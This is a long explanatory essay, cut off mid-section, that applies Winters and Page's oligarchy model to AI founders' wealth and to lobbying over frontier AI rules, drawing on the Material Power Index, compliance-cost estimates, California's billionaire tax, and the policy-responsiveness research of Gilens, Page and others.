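# Winters and Page's Model of Oligarchy and AI Developers' Lobbying over Frontier AI Rules

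## What Winters and Page mean by oligarchy

The oligarchy model of American politics, which Jeffrey Winters and Benjamin Page proposed in *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009), holds that a very small number of very rich Americans may be able to dominate policy on certain issues closely tied to their wealth. They may be able to do so without holding office themselves, even though the country has free elections. Winters and Page are both political scientists at Northwestern University. Page studies American politics, and Winters was known until then mainly for work on Indonesia.

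The theory can now be applied to artificial intelligence. In the past few years, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have tried to impose legal duties on OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable AI systems. Founders, executives and investors in the industry, some of them among the richest people alive, have paid for election campaigns and lobbied over those duties, some for weaker rules and others for stronger ones. Whether this counts as oligarchy depends on the definition, and Winters and Page define the word more narrowly than most people do.

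### Power without office or conspiracy

Winters and Page start from Aristotle, who defined oligarchy as rule by the wealthy few, rather than by any small group. An oligarch is a person, not a company, who commands enough wealth to use it politically to defend or enlarge a personal fortune. Winters adds in *Oligarchy in the U.S.A.* that oligarchs need not own the resources they command, which matters for founders and executives who direct far more money than they own. Oligarchy is then the politics of wealth defense, which includes whatever oligarchs do, or pay others to do, to stop anyone from taking, taxing or curtailing what they have.

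Winters and Page first argue that wealth is a distinct kind of power resource. A senator needs votes and a union leader needs members, but rich people can hire a lobbyist without anyone's approval. Wealth also gives its owners a reason to act. In a 2011 essay for The American Interest, Winters argued that large fortunes have always attracted threats, so their owners share an interest in deflecting them even if they agree on nothing else. Being poor gives people no means to act and does not by itself give them a common program.

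Winters concludes from this that oligarchs can be powerful without coordinating, though networks help, contrary to the usual suspicion that the rich are powerful because they meet and plot. Ordinary citizens, he argues, have to organize, and stay organized for years, before their money counts for anything in politics. One oligarch acting alone can match the resources of tens of thousands of them. Winters and Page tried to measure the gap with a Material Power Index, the ratio of a rich group's average wealth or income to that of ordinary people.

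Oligarchy also does not require oligarchs to hold office. In the preface to *Oligarchy*, Winters (2011) compares Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire mayor of New York, with Marcus Licinius Crassus, who spent a fortune to become consul in Rome. For Crassus, holding office was one of the most important ways to protect his wealth. Courts and police protected Bloomberg's property whether or not he held office, and Winters attributes his campaigns mostly to vanity.

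Oligarchs don't have to defend their wealth personally. In an interview for PBS's *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies* (2026), Winters said they can play golf while the lawyers, accountants and lobbyists they pay work for them. Some do nothing at all and leave the defense of large fortunes to others who have the same interest.

Winters and Page reviewed earlier research for the routes by which wealth might reach policy, and named four. They called these possible mechanisms, and the descriptions here draw on Winters's later accounts:

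- Lobbying: professionals press officials all year round to insert, cut or block particular pieces of law.
- Elections: candidates need money up to two years before anyone votes, so donors narrow the field in what Winters calls the "wealth primary".
- Opinion shaping: oligarchs finance think tanks and commentators, whose arguments frame public debate and give lobbyists their material.
- The US Constitution: the Senate, the president's veto and the Supreme Court each offer a place to stop a law that the House of Representatives has passed.

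Winters considers campaign donations neither the main tool of oligarchs nor the best one, and cites a study by Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro of the fight over the federal estate tax. The study found that contributions mattered little, and that decades of spending on think tanks mattered more by changing what people considered a reasonable position on taxes.

### The two boldest claims

Winters and Page's first claim is that a country can be an oligarchy on a few issues and a democracy on the rest. They regard the two systems as compatible and often fused. *Editor's Introduction* (Isaac, 2009) quotes at length a passage in which they write that it does not follow from their argument "that the wealthy dominate all facets of politics." Ordinary political struggle may decide many questions of race, religion, guns or the environment, which matter a great deal to ordinary citizens but divide the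 wealthy or don't interest them. Winters later argued, however, that oligarchs have something close to a veto when concentrated wealth is threatened.

The second is that struggles among oligarchs do not cancel their power. This conflicts with pluralism, the view associated with the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, which grants that some groups have unusual influence but holds that they compete and check one another. Winters accepts that the rich disagree, often bitterly, but denies that this weakens them where their wealth is at stake. In the estate tax fight, people worth $5 million to $15 million wanted a higher exemption and would accept a higher rate on estates above it. The very richest wanted full repeal or, failing that, a low rate with a low exemption. The very richest won, but the two camps were fighting over which rich people would pay less.

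Winters limits that claim to policies where oligarchs share an interest, and says that on other policies their influence is small or does cancel out. So finding rich people on both sides of a dispute isn't enough to show that their influence cancels out. It also matters whether the dispute threatens wealth as such or only divides it. This question arises in AI politics, where rival funders back opposing sides.

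The main historical case in the essay for The American Interest is the early federal income tax. In 1894 Congress taxed only the very richest Americans. Their lawyers took the law to the Supreme Court, which struck it down five to four. The tax came back after a constitutional amendment in 1913, again on roughly the top 1 percent, and during World War I the top rate rose from 7 percent to 77 percent. Many of the rich stopped filing returns. By 1921 their filings had fallen to 19 percent of the 1916 level, while the merely affluent, who lacked the lawyers and were less willing to take the risk, filed more than before. Congress then cut taxes on the richest in 1921, 1924 and 1926, lowering the top rate to 25 percent and moving much of the burden onto the households just below them.

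Those households outnumbered the oligarchs about a hundred to one. They also had education, contacts and political skill, the usual explanations for why the well-off do better in politics than the poor, but they still lost. This case is therefore a better test than a contest between rich and poor, who differ in too many ways at once. However, Congress had raised the rate for a war, so it was likely to come down afterward no matter who asked. The end of the war is a weaker explanation for why the relief went to the very top.

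Winters and Page did not think they had proved much of this in 2009. They wrote that the wealthiest "may" exert vastly greater influence, and that "perhaps" the top tenth of 1 percent has enough power to dominate in some areas. Isaac saw strong evidence for a provisional yes to their question, but described the article as a research agenda more than a test of a hypothesis.

### Four types of oligarchy, and the hired defense of wealth

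In *Oligarchy*, Winters (2011) extends the theory from the modern United States back to chiefs of about 2300 BCE. He sorts cases by whether the rich wield force themselves and whether rule works through shared institutions or particular persons. The chapter *Ruling Oligarchies* attributes these differences to where the danger to wealth comes from, which can be the poor below, other oligarchs alongside, or a ruler or state above.

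| Type | Who supplies the force | How rule works | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warring | Each oligarch, with private fighters | Fragmented, with oligarchs fighting one another | Medieval European lords, early chiefdoms |
| Ruling | The oligarchs, separately or through a joint force | The rich govern together through institutions | Classical Athens, the Roman Republic |
| Sultanistic | A single ruler | One person governs, over weak laws | Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Marcos |
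| Civil | An armed state | Impersonal law binds the rich too | The United States, Singapore |

The United States is in the last row because it meets the four conditions in the chapter *Civil Oligarchies*. Its oligarchs have no armies, and only the state supplies the force that protects their property. They do not rule, or if they hold office, they do not hold it as oligarchs or on behalf of oligarchs. The state that protects them works through bureaucracies rather than personal favor. Singapore is in the same row, so a civil oligarchy need not be democratic.

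Once the state guarantees property, oligarchs no longer have to worry about bandits and rival lords, but the state can still tax them. Winters therefore expects the rich in a civil oligarchy to put nearly all their political resources into protecting their income, and his evidence is overwhelmingly about taxes.

Winters first called the people who do this work the income defense industry and now calls them the wealth defense industry. One part of the industry works with existing law. Its lawyers, accountants and wealth managers design tax shelters and write "opinion letters", legal memos costing up to $3 million that justify a client's non-payment in case the tax authority questions it. Winters describes shelters that the accounting firm KPMG sold to about 350 clients between 1997 and 2001. They produced $8.4 billion in paper losses, and KPMG had calculated beforehand that its fees would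 exceed any fine for failing to disclose the shelters. The other part of the industry keeps the law easy to exploit by lobbying for favorable clauses and against threatening ones. The industry's professionals do this for a living, so they can keep going without ideological conviction, and volunteers rarely have the same staying power.

### Oligarchs and elites

Much writing about elites does not distinguish the rich from other powerful people. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills described a small, closely connected group who ran America's major institutions. The sociologist Robert Michels had argued earlier that every large organization comes to be run by a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller observes that if oligarchy meant only rule by a few, every representative democracy would be an oligarchy, since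 members of Congress have more political power than other citizens.

Winters distinguishes elites from oligarchs by the source of their power. Gandhi and Martin Luther King were elites, he said in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), because millions of people admired and followed them. A dictator or a drug lord is also an elite. An oligarch's power comes from money, and although one person can be both an elite and an oligarch, the remedies for the two kinds of power differ. In the last chapter of the book, *Conclusions*, Winters renames Michels's rule a law of elitism and argues that wider participation is the cure for it. Wider participation threatens oligarchs only when voters use it to redistribute wealth.

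The distinction is useful in AI policy, where people use both kinds of power. The same company may employ a scientist whose testimony persuades a senator and enrich an investor who pays for advertisements against that senator. Winters's theory covers only the investor, whose influence comes from money rather than expertise.

### Is it true by definition?

In 2012, the reviewer of *Oligarchy* for the French online journal La Vie des idées asked when a political system would not be an oligarchy under these definitions. The objection is serious because if an oligarch is anyone with a vast fortune that could serve political ends, and oligarchy is whatever such people do to protect their fortunes, then every country with vast fortunes is an oligarchy. Calling the United States one adds nothing to the statement that it has billionaires. The reviewer also objected that Winters tends to assume, without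 demonstrating it, that warlords and dictators are motivated by wealth defense, and preferred to speak of "oligarchic elements" in a democracy where the very rich have won considerable control over their own taxes.

Wealth gives people power without determining how they use it, Winters told Omar Ocampo of the Institute for Policy Studies in an interview. Most oligarchs have used theirs to defend their wealth, but it "doesn't have to be that way." Wealth defense is therefore a strong tendency, which evidence could contradict. Some societies had no concentrated wealth and so no oligarchs, and Winters counts Russia and China after their revolutions among them. Most importantly, the power of oligarchs rises and falls. It is greatest in what he calls the politics of the ordinary and weakest in deep crises such as depressions and wars. Between about 1935 and 1975, the wealth of America's top 1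 percent stopped growing, while the average household's living standard tripled.

The reply works, but it means the theory's testable content lies in the claim that oligarchs win on wealth issues, against majorities and even against the merely rich. The claims that oligarchs exist in the United States and have some political weight are close to true by definition.

The middle of the twentieth century is awkward for Winters because, by his own account, the top income tax rate stayed above 90 percent until 1964, long after the war had ended and through both terms of a Republican president. He explains the delay in lowering it by the strength of unions and the time oligarchs needed to build their defense industry. He may be right, but if every defeat of the rich counts as a crisis or its aftermath, the argument becomes circular again, so anyone who uses the model has to say in advance what would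 count as a defeat.

*Making Sense of Oligarchy*, a 2026 preprint, argues that Winters's theory cannot explain oligarchic power in democracies because it neglects how that power depends on capitalism. If this is right, a theory about rich people defending their fortunes could overlook influence that nobody has to exercise, as when a government avoids a policy for fear of driving investment away. Political scientists call this structural power, and AI companies that are spending heavily on data centers have some of it.

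### From taxes to AI

Winters and Page's model is not about AI. When asked about AI on Democracy Now! in May 2026, Winters said that very few people control it and that it could lead to extreme inequality if it also puts large numbers of people out of work. He did not discuss safety rules or the lobbying over them. A Prospect review of his 2026 book *The Blind Spot* mentions AI among his remedies only as a reason for workers to unionize before the layoffs come.

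Applying the model to AI rules therefore extends it in a way that isn't obvious. A safety requirement doesn't take people's fortunes as a tax does. Winters and Page count the environment among the issues decided democratically, although environmental rules cost companies and their shareholders a lot of money. AI rules might belong in the same group, or they might belong with taxes if they threaten enough of what a few people own.

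The rules in question concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, because nobody can measure it fully before the model exists. Lawmakers have mostly used a stand-in: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. With one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the total is about 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 draws its line there. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a line ten times lower, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

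Such a threshold determines which developers have special duties. A model above it is not necessarily dangerous, and a small model trained with better methods can outperform an older one above the threshold. The threshold is attractive because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and because most start-ups and university laboratories stay below it. The duties fall on the few companies that can pay for training on that scale.

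Those companies' duties vary from law to law. A common one is to publish a safety plan explaining how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Another is to report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. Some proposals add outside audits. The strictest would forbid a developer to release a model if it cannot reduce the model's risks to an acceptable level. Publishing a plan costs a large company little, while a ban on release can keep a product off the market, so the stakes of two laws that both regulate "frontier AI" may be very different.

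In the United States, there is also the question of whether the federal government or the states decide. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. Congress can replace state rules with federal duties that are equally strict or weaker, or with none. States wrote the first American frontier AI rules, so a developer that objects to them can fight them state by state or try to get Congress to preempt them all with a single law.

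## Whose wealth frontier AI rules put at stake

Winters and Page's model applies to frontier AI rules only if the rules threaten large personal fortunes and their owners act to protect them. Almost every regulated business lobbies against rules that cost it money, and Winters and Page would not call most of that lobbying oligarchy. The size of the fortunes is easier to measure than how much the rules threaten them.

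### How large the fortunes are

Winters's Material Power Index gives the average American in the bottom 90 percent a value of one. Anyone richer has a multiple of that:

Material Power Index = wealth (or income) of a rich person or group ÷ average wealth (or income) of the bottom 90 percent,

where a group's wealth means the average for its members. In his essay for The American Interest, the very top of the income distribution came out at just over 10,000. Winters remarks that Roman senators had about the same advantage over a society of slaves and farmers. By wealth, the richest Americans reached 30,000, or 50,000 without home equity. The weakest people he counted as oligarchs had an index between 125 and 200, while people just above the 90th percentile of income had only four to seven.

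For AI founders, wealth is a better basis than income because most of their wealth is in shares they have not sold. A founder's stake can gain billions of dollars in a year when the founder reports little more than a salary on their tax return.

The calculation uses the average wealth of the bottom 90 percent of Americans, which is about $452,000 per household. CBS News reported that the richest 1 percent held about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and that the bottom 90 percent together held roughly as much. The Federal Reserve's *Household Count in the 50th to 90th Wealth Percentiles* (2025) lists 54.0 million households between those percentiles, which implies about 121.6 million in the bottom 90 percent.

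Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of its seven co-founders, had a net worth of $15.5 billion in August 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. His index is

$15.5 billion ÷ $452,000 ≈ 34,000.

That is slightly above Winters's figure for the richest Americans in 2011, though his figure describes a group and this one a single person.

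Households near the 90th percentile pull up the bottom 90 percent's average of $452,000, and most of the group has far less. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50% (1st to 50th Wealth Percentiles)* (2026) puts the poorer half's total at $4.28 trillion, or about $63,000 per household. Measured against the poorer half, Amodei's index is about 240,000, seven times what it is against the bottom 90 percent. Winters's choice of the bottom 90 percent is more cautious because it counts many comfortable professionals as ordinary.

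| Fortune counted | Amount | Index against bottom 90% | Index against bottom 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, August 2026 estimate | $15.5 billion | 34,000 | 240,000 |
| Amodei, Bloomberg's lower estimate | $8 billion | 18,000 | 130,000 |
| Amodei, if he could raise cash on only a tenth of the August figure | $1.55 billion | 3,400 | 24,000 |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, stake according to his 2026 court testimony | nearly $30 billion | 66,000 | 470,000 |

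The two estimates of Amodei's wealth differ because Anthropic is a private company and outsiders don't know exactly how much of it the founders own. NDTV reported Bloomberg's estimate of $8 billion for each co-founder when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, with each owning less than 1 percent. Forbes's estimate for Amodei at the same valuation was $16.6 billion, which would be a stake of about 1.7 percent.

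Founders also can't spend shares on politics until they sell them or borrow against them, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But Amodei would need to raise cash on only 0.6 percent of his estimated fortune to have about $90 million, which gives an index of 200, the upper end of Winters's range for the weakest oligarchs. A fair comparison that leaves out a founder's unsold shares would also leave out ordinary families' houses, which raises the index again.

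None of these numbers measures influence. Winters writes that there is "no precise algorithm" for turning money into political power, and that an oligarch with a spare $1 billion may not be a thousand times more powerful than one with $1 million. A founder with an index of 34,000 who never calls an official or funds a campaign has used none of that power. According to La Vie des idées, Winters builds on Robert Dahl's formula, in which a group's real effectiveness depends on its potential for control and its potential for unity. The index covers only the potential for control. Winters thinks the very rich are united against taxes on wealth, but it isn't obvious that they are united about AI.

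### Persons and companies

Winters's theory is hard to apply to AI lobbying because companies do most of it, and in his theory a corporation cannot be an oligarch. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines company and personal donations in a total of more than $180 million for the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A combined total makes sense for a group that wants to change election law, because the law lets both companies and billionaires spend without limit. Testing Winters's theory requires separating the personal money from the company money first.

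A founder who gives $10 million of personal money bears the whole cost, but when a company gives that much, its shareholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own. If all of Amodei's $15.5 billion is in Anthropic and the company is worth $965 billion, he owns 1.6 percent and his share of the cost is $160,000, though he may have had a large say over the full $10 million. Political spending therefore costs someone who controls a company much less than it costs an equally rich person who doesn't, and the index does not account for this. The other shareholders also get most of the benefit if the lobbying works.

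It seems fair to treat a company as a stand-in for certain people when they control its decisions and have most of their wealth in it. Anthropic comes close to meeting both conditions. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the seven co-founders will jointly receive a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. Their control is limited, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

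*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this arrangement with the ones Zuckerberg and Musk use. So if Meta's lobbying counts as Zuckerberg's, most of Anthropic's lobbying should count as its founders', including when Anthropic lobbies for regulation.

OpenAI is a harder case for Winters's model. Brockman's personal donations fit the model directly, but the company's lobbying fits it less well. Altman runs OpenAI but owns no direct stake in it, though Forbes estimates his other investments at $3.5 billion. Brockman has a very large stake, but it is only about 3 percent of a company worth close to $1 trillion, and he is not its chief executive.

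Winters's definition does offer a possible answer to this, since his oligarchs command wealth and need not own it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, more than its seven founders' combined fortunes even at Forbes's higher estimate. But the founders can't legally treat that money as their own, and if controlling a large budget made an executive an oligarch, the head of any big company or pension fund would be one. It would be just as broad to count a company's lobbying as oligarchy because some of its shareholders are billionaires. Nearly all corporate lobbying would then qualify, and "oligarchy" would mean no more than "business influence".

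### What the rules cost a developer

The most common frontier rules require safety plans and incident reports, which cost a company of this size little. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already follow. As a supporter of the law, Anthropic had a reason to call it easy to obey, but its claim about existing practice is plausible because most of the work is testing models and writing up the results.

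Suppose that compliance nonetheless takes 100 extra employees at $500,000 each, which costs $50 million a year. At 5 percent interest, $1 billion would pay for this indefinitely, and that is about 0.1 percent of a $965 billion valuation. For Amodei, 0.1 percent of his estimated fortune is about $16 million. A 1 percent change in the value of the shares would change his wealth by ten times as much.

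Fines don't change this much. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would be about $2 billion, a serious penalty but only 0.2 percent of its valuation.

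A rule that keeps a product off the market can cost a developer sales. In early June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, the broadly available Fable and Mythos, which only approved customers could use. Three days later an order from the US Department of Commerce had taken both offline, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $180 million a day from all its models. Unless customers left for a competitor, blocking a single new model would cost less than that, because they could keep using the older ones.

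Mowshowitz's account also gives a rough idea of what it costs to fall behind. In the third quarter, Anthropic's models were weaker than usual relative to OpenAI's, and its revenue grew by 45 percent in three months, which counted as a disappointment. The company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news, and Mowshowitz thinks it would have fallen further if traders hadn't already known about the poor quarter. Four percent of $965 billion is $39 billion. A rule that held back one developer's models for a few months while rivals kept releasing theirs might cost that developer a similar amount.

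If a rule slowed every developer equally, none would lose ground to the others, though all would earn revenue later. Anthropic appears to reason this way. Mowshowitz reads its registration statement as saying that the company will slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A developer that reasons this way could accept a strict national rule but fight a weaker one that exempted some competitors.

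Liability, the duty to pay for harm, could cost developers the most, but its cost is also the least certain. If a developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and courts made it pay, the expected cost would be $500 million a year, ten times the assumed cost of compliance. The probability and the damage figure are invented for illustration, and nobody has good estimates of either. A company can lose everything it has, but no more, so a strict liability rule comes closer than any other frontier rule to putting a whole fortune at risk.

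Wealth defense therefore easily explains why developers would oppose liability or limits on release, but it doesn't easily explain opposition to a rule that, taken on its own, only requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Developers may still fight such a rule because they expect a more expensive one to follow. Having no rule can also be costly. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected Anthropic and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours and to have another in six weeks. He argued that government by sudden reaction has a "chilling effect" on research. A founder who cared only about money might prefer a predictable law, so support for regulation doesn't prove public spirit.

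### A tax on the same people

California's proposed billionaire tax makes a good comparison, because it fell on some of the same people and is exactly the kind of threat that Winters had in mind. Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have taken 5 percent, once, of the net worth of anyone worth more than about $1 billion who lived in the state on January 1 of that year. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains that the rate applied to the whole fortune, apart from a short phase-in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. On a fortune like Amodei's the bill would have been

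5% × $15.5 billion = $775 million,

nearly 50 times the $16 million that a generous estimate of compliance costs would take from him. A frontier rule would have to lower Anthropic's valuation by 5 percent, or $48 billion, to hurt such a founder as much. The estimated cost of complying with a disclosure law is nowhere near that. A few months of falling behind rivals might be.

Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, reports that voters rejected the tax by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent, and that opponents spent $378.4 million on defeating it and promoting two rival measures, while supporters spent $33.5 million. The largest individual donor was Sergey Brin, who gave about $102 million. He co-founded Google, which is one of the main frontier developers, but he became rich from internet search long before that. The tax would have taken about $102 million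 from a fortune of $2 billion, and Brin's is many times larger, so his spending made financial sense if it even slightly improved the odds of defeating the tax.

The donors also tried to use Proposition 42 to prevent another billionaire tax. Wallace (2026) explains in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* that the measure amends the state constitution to bar new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. California had never taxed most of this wealth, but it could have. The measure was narrowly ahead a week after the election, and Lookout's *Election 2026* lists it as passed.

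This looks very much like what Winters's theory describes, since rich people spent their own money to stop a direct threat to their wealth and then made the threat harder to repeat. But it doesn't prove that the money decided the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, campaigned against the tax on the ground that rich residents would leave, and some voters may have believed him. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) describes economists as sharply divided over whether the state would gain from the tax. A union also got the tax onto the ballot and won 47 percent of the vote for it while its opponents raised ten times as much money, which is inconsistent with the rich having near-total control over wealth issues.

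Frontier rules apply to companies, which do most of the fighting over them, whereas the tax would have fallen on individuals, who funded the campaign against it. This may be why oligarchs are easy to identify in the tax campaign, while in AI their efforts are hard to distinguish from ordinary business lobbying. The people subject to the tax could also easily see what it would cost them. Estimating the cost of a frontier rule requires guesses about future products, accidents and competitors, and people with the same financial interest can guess differently.

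### Motives other than money

Developers and investors rarely give protecting their wealth as their reason for opposing or supporting a rule. Opponents of strict rules often argue that slowing American companies would help Chinese ones, or that delay would deprive people of new medicines and other benefits. Supporters cite safety. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Brin compared the billionaire tax to the Soviet socialism he fled as a child.

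These reasons can be sincere and also convenient. What people do when a principle would cost them money is better evidence of sincerity than what they say, and some arguments about competition with China can be tested this way. A company that sells chips gives up revenue if it supports limits on selling them to China, while a developer that buys chips loses nothing by supporting the same limits and may gain if they hold back a rival. A developer that warns about China weakens its own argument if it publishes its best models for anyone to download, including Chinese companies.

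Belief in the technology's benefits is harder to test as a motive, because it would lead someone to support the same policy as the wish to profit would. One could compare people who hold similar views but have different stakes, such as founders with shares and academics without them, or see whether investors change their minds after selling. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but his case isn't a clean test, because he has other investments and gains power and standing from the company's success.

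A safety motive would be most convincing if a developer supported rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Supporting a law that requires what the developer already does is weak evidence, because the law might burden competitors more. Maxwell Zeff reports in the newsletter Model Behavior that Anthropic has mounted a coordinated campaign for state laws on catastrophic risk but has put less political effort into laws on job losses or the cost of data centers. Anthropic told him that it is eager to work with lawmakers on those subjects too. Laws on data center costs would probably be more expensive for Anthropic than safety reports, so the pattern is consistent with self-interest, but it is equally consistent with a sincere belief that catastrophic risk is the most urgent problem.

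Founders' plans for their money are a little more informative. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If Amodei kept a fifth of $15.5 billion, he would have $3.1 billion and an index of about 6,900. The pledge is some evidence against a wish to be as rich as possible. But it is a promise, and a founder who means to give a fortune away still has a reason to make it larger first. The founder also decides where the money goes until it is gone, so the pledge is better evidence about motive than about power.

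Some founders may want control of the technology more than they want wealth. The Class F share looks like an example, since it carries votes but no profits. The reviewer for La Vie des idées made a similar point about Winters's warlords, distinguishing those who gather wealth to stay in power from those who seek power to protect wealth. Winters's book partly allows for this, because its definition of an oligarch includes people who defend an "exclusive social position". But if that phrase covers a founder's wish to steer AI, almost anything a founder does in politics becomes wealth defense, and the founder's motive can no longer be evidence for or against the theory.

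Motive affects whether a case is oligarchy in Winters's sense, but not how much influence money has. A billionaire who blocks a rule out of sincere fear of China has still used wealth in a way other citizens can't. The French reviewer did not expect rival billionaires to check such influence, because a billionaire with a cause usually won't face another with the opposite cause. The reviewer worried more about billionaires who use their money to control policy beyond taxation than about those who only protect their fortunes from taxes.

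## Evidence that policy follows the preferences of the rich

Evidence that rich people dominate policy has to show that their wishes change what governments do. Their wealth and motives alone can't establish this. The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Page and Martin Gilens, a political scientist then at Princeton. They compared what Americans at different incomes wanted with what the federal government later did, and listed Winters's account of oligarchy among the relevant theories. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial influence on policy, and that average citizens have little or none. Journalists reported this as proof that America is an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not claimed. Later work has shown that the data are much less decisive than the article or the headlines suggested.

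### Matching polls to laws

Gilens and a team of assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. They ended up with 1,779 proposals. For each one, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. The team then searched news reports and government records and found that 588 of the proposed changes, about a third, happened within four years.

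They also recorded where 43 powerful interest groups and industries stood, and combined their positions into a single score:

alignment = ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1),

where a group with only a mild preference counts as half. The logarithm gives each additional group less weight. The first group in favor adds 0.69 to the score, and the eleventh adds only 0.09.

Gilens and Page used a regression to estimate how much a policy's chance of adoption rises with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same. They scaled each predictor from 0 to 1, so a larger coefficient means a stronger link with adoption.

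| Whose preferences | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient with all three together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The influence of average citizens disappears once the regression controls for the preferences of the affluent and interest groups, though it seems substantial when average citizens are considered alone. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance was 18 percent if one in five affluent people wanted it and 45 percent if four in five did.

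Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because there were more of them on each issue. Individual groups of the two kinds were about equally influential. Gilens and Page were surprised to find almost no correlation between what business groups wanted and what affluent people wanted. The affluent tended to prefer less government spending on practically everything, while industries lobbied for the spending that benefited them. Companies' lobbying positions are therefore a poor guide to what affluent individuals want, which makes it hard to test a theory about rich people with evidence about firms.

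### Affluent households are not oligarchs

A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, writes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much between them. On Winters's Material Power Index, people at this level score far below his weakest oligarchs.

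Ordinary surveys include too few very rich people to analyze, so Gilens and Page used the affluent as a proxy. They had some evidence that the proxy works. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They also argued that because the proxy is imprecise, the wealthy must have more influence than the study's estimates show.

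That argument assumes that the affluent coefficient reflects the power of people much richer than the affluent. It might instead reflect the affluent's own power, since there are millions of them and they vote, volunteer and donate more than poorer people. Gilens and Page concede that they can't separate the two explanations with their data. Using the affluent as a proxy for oligarchs also fits badly with Winters's main historical case, in which the very richest shifted the income tax of the 1920s onto the households just below them. If he is right, the affluent sometimes lose when oligarchs win, and researchers using this proxy would count those wins as defeats.

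The set of proposals is also a problem, because pollsters ask about policies that many people have heard of. Gilens and Page note that tax breaks for one or two companies are underrepresented, and these resemble the obscure clauses that Winters thinks the wealth defense industry is best at obtaining. The data could therefore miss much of what his theory describes.

### Getting one's way without influence

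Suppose the government considers 100 proposals and always does what affluent citizens want. If average citizens agree with the affluent on 90 of the proposals, they get their way 90 times even though they have no influence. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". If the affluent changed their minds about those 90 proposals, average citizens would lose on all 100.

The data in Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* (2017) look a lot like this imaginary example. Majorities of the middle and the affluent, whom the paper calls the rich, were on the same side of 89.6 percent of the proposals, which left 185 disagreements in 22 years. The affluent got their way in 98 of them, or 53 percent, and the middle in 87. In the imaginary example, the affluent would have won every disagreement.

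A nearly even split could mean that the two groups have equal influence or that neither has any. Most proposals fail, and the affluent were more often the side that wanted change, so they would have won only about 47 percent of these disagreements if adoption had nothing to do with who was in favor. Their actual 53 percent is therefore slightly better than it looks. Changes that only the affluent majority wanted passed 37 percent of the time, against 26 percent for changes that only the middle wanted. Branham and colleagues report this difference as just statistically significant, though it would fall a little short on an ordinary two-sided test.

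They also added the poor, at the 10th percentile:

| Groups with a majority in favor | Proposals | Share adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Poor and middle, without the affluent | 54 | 20.4% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

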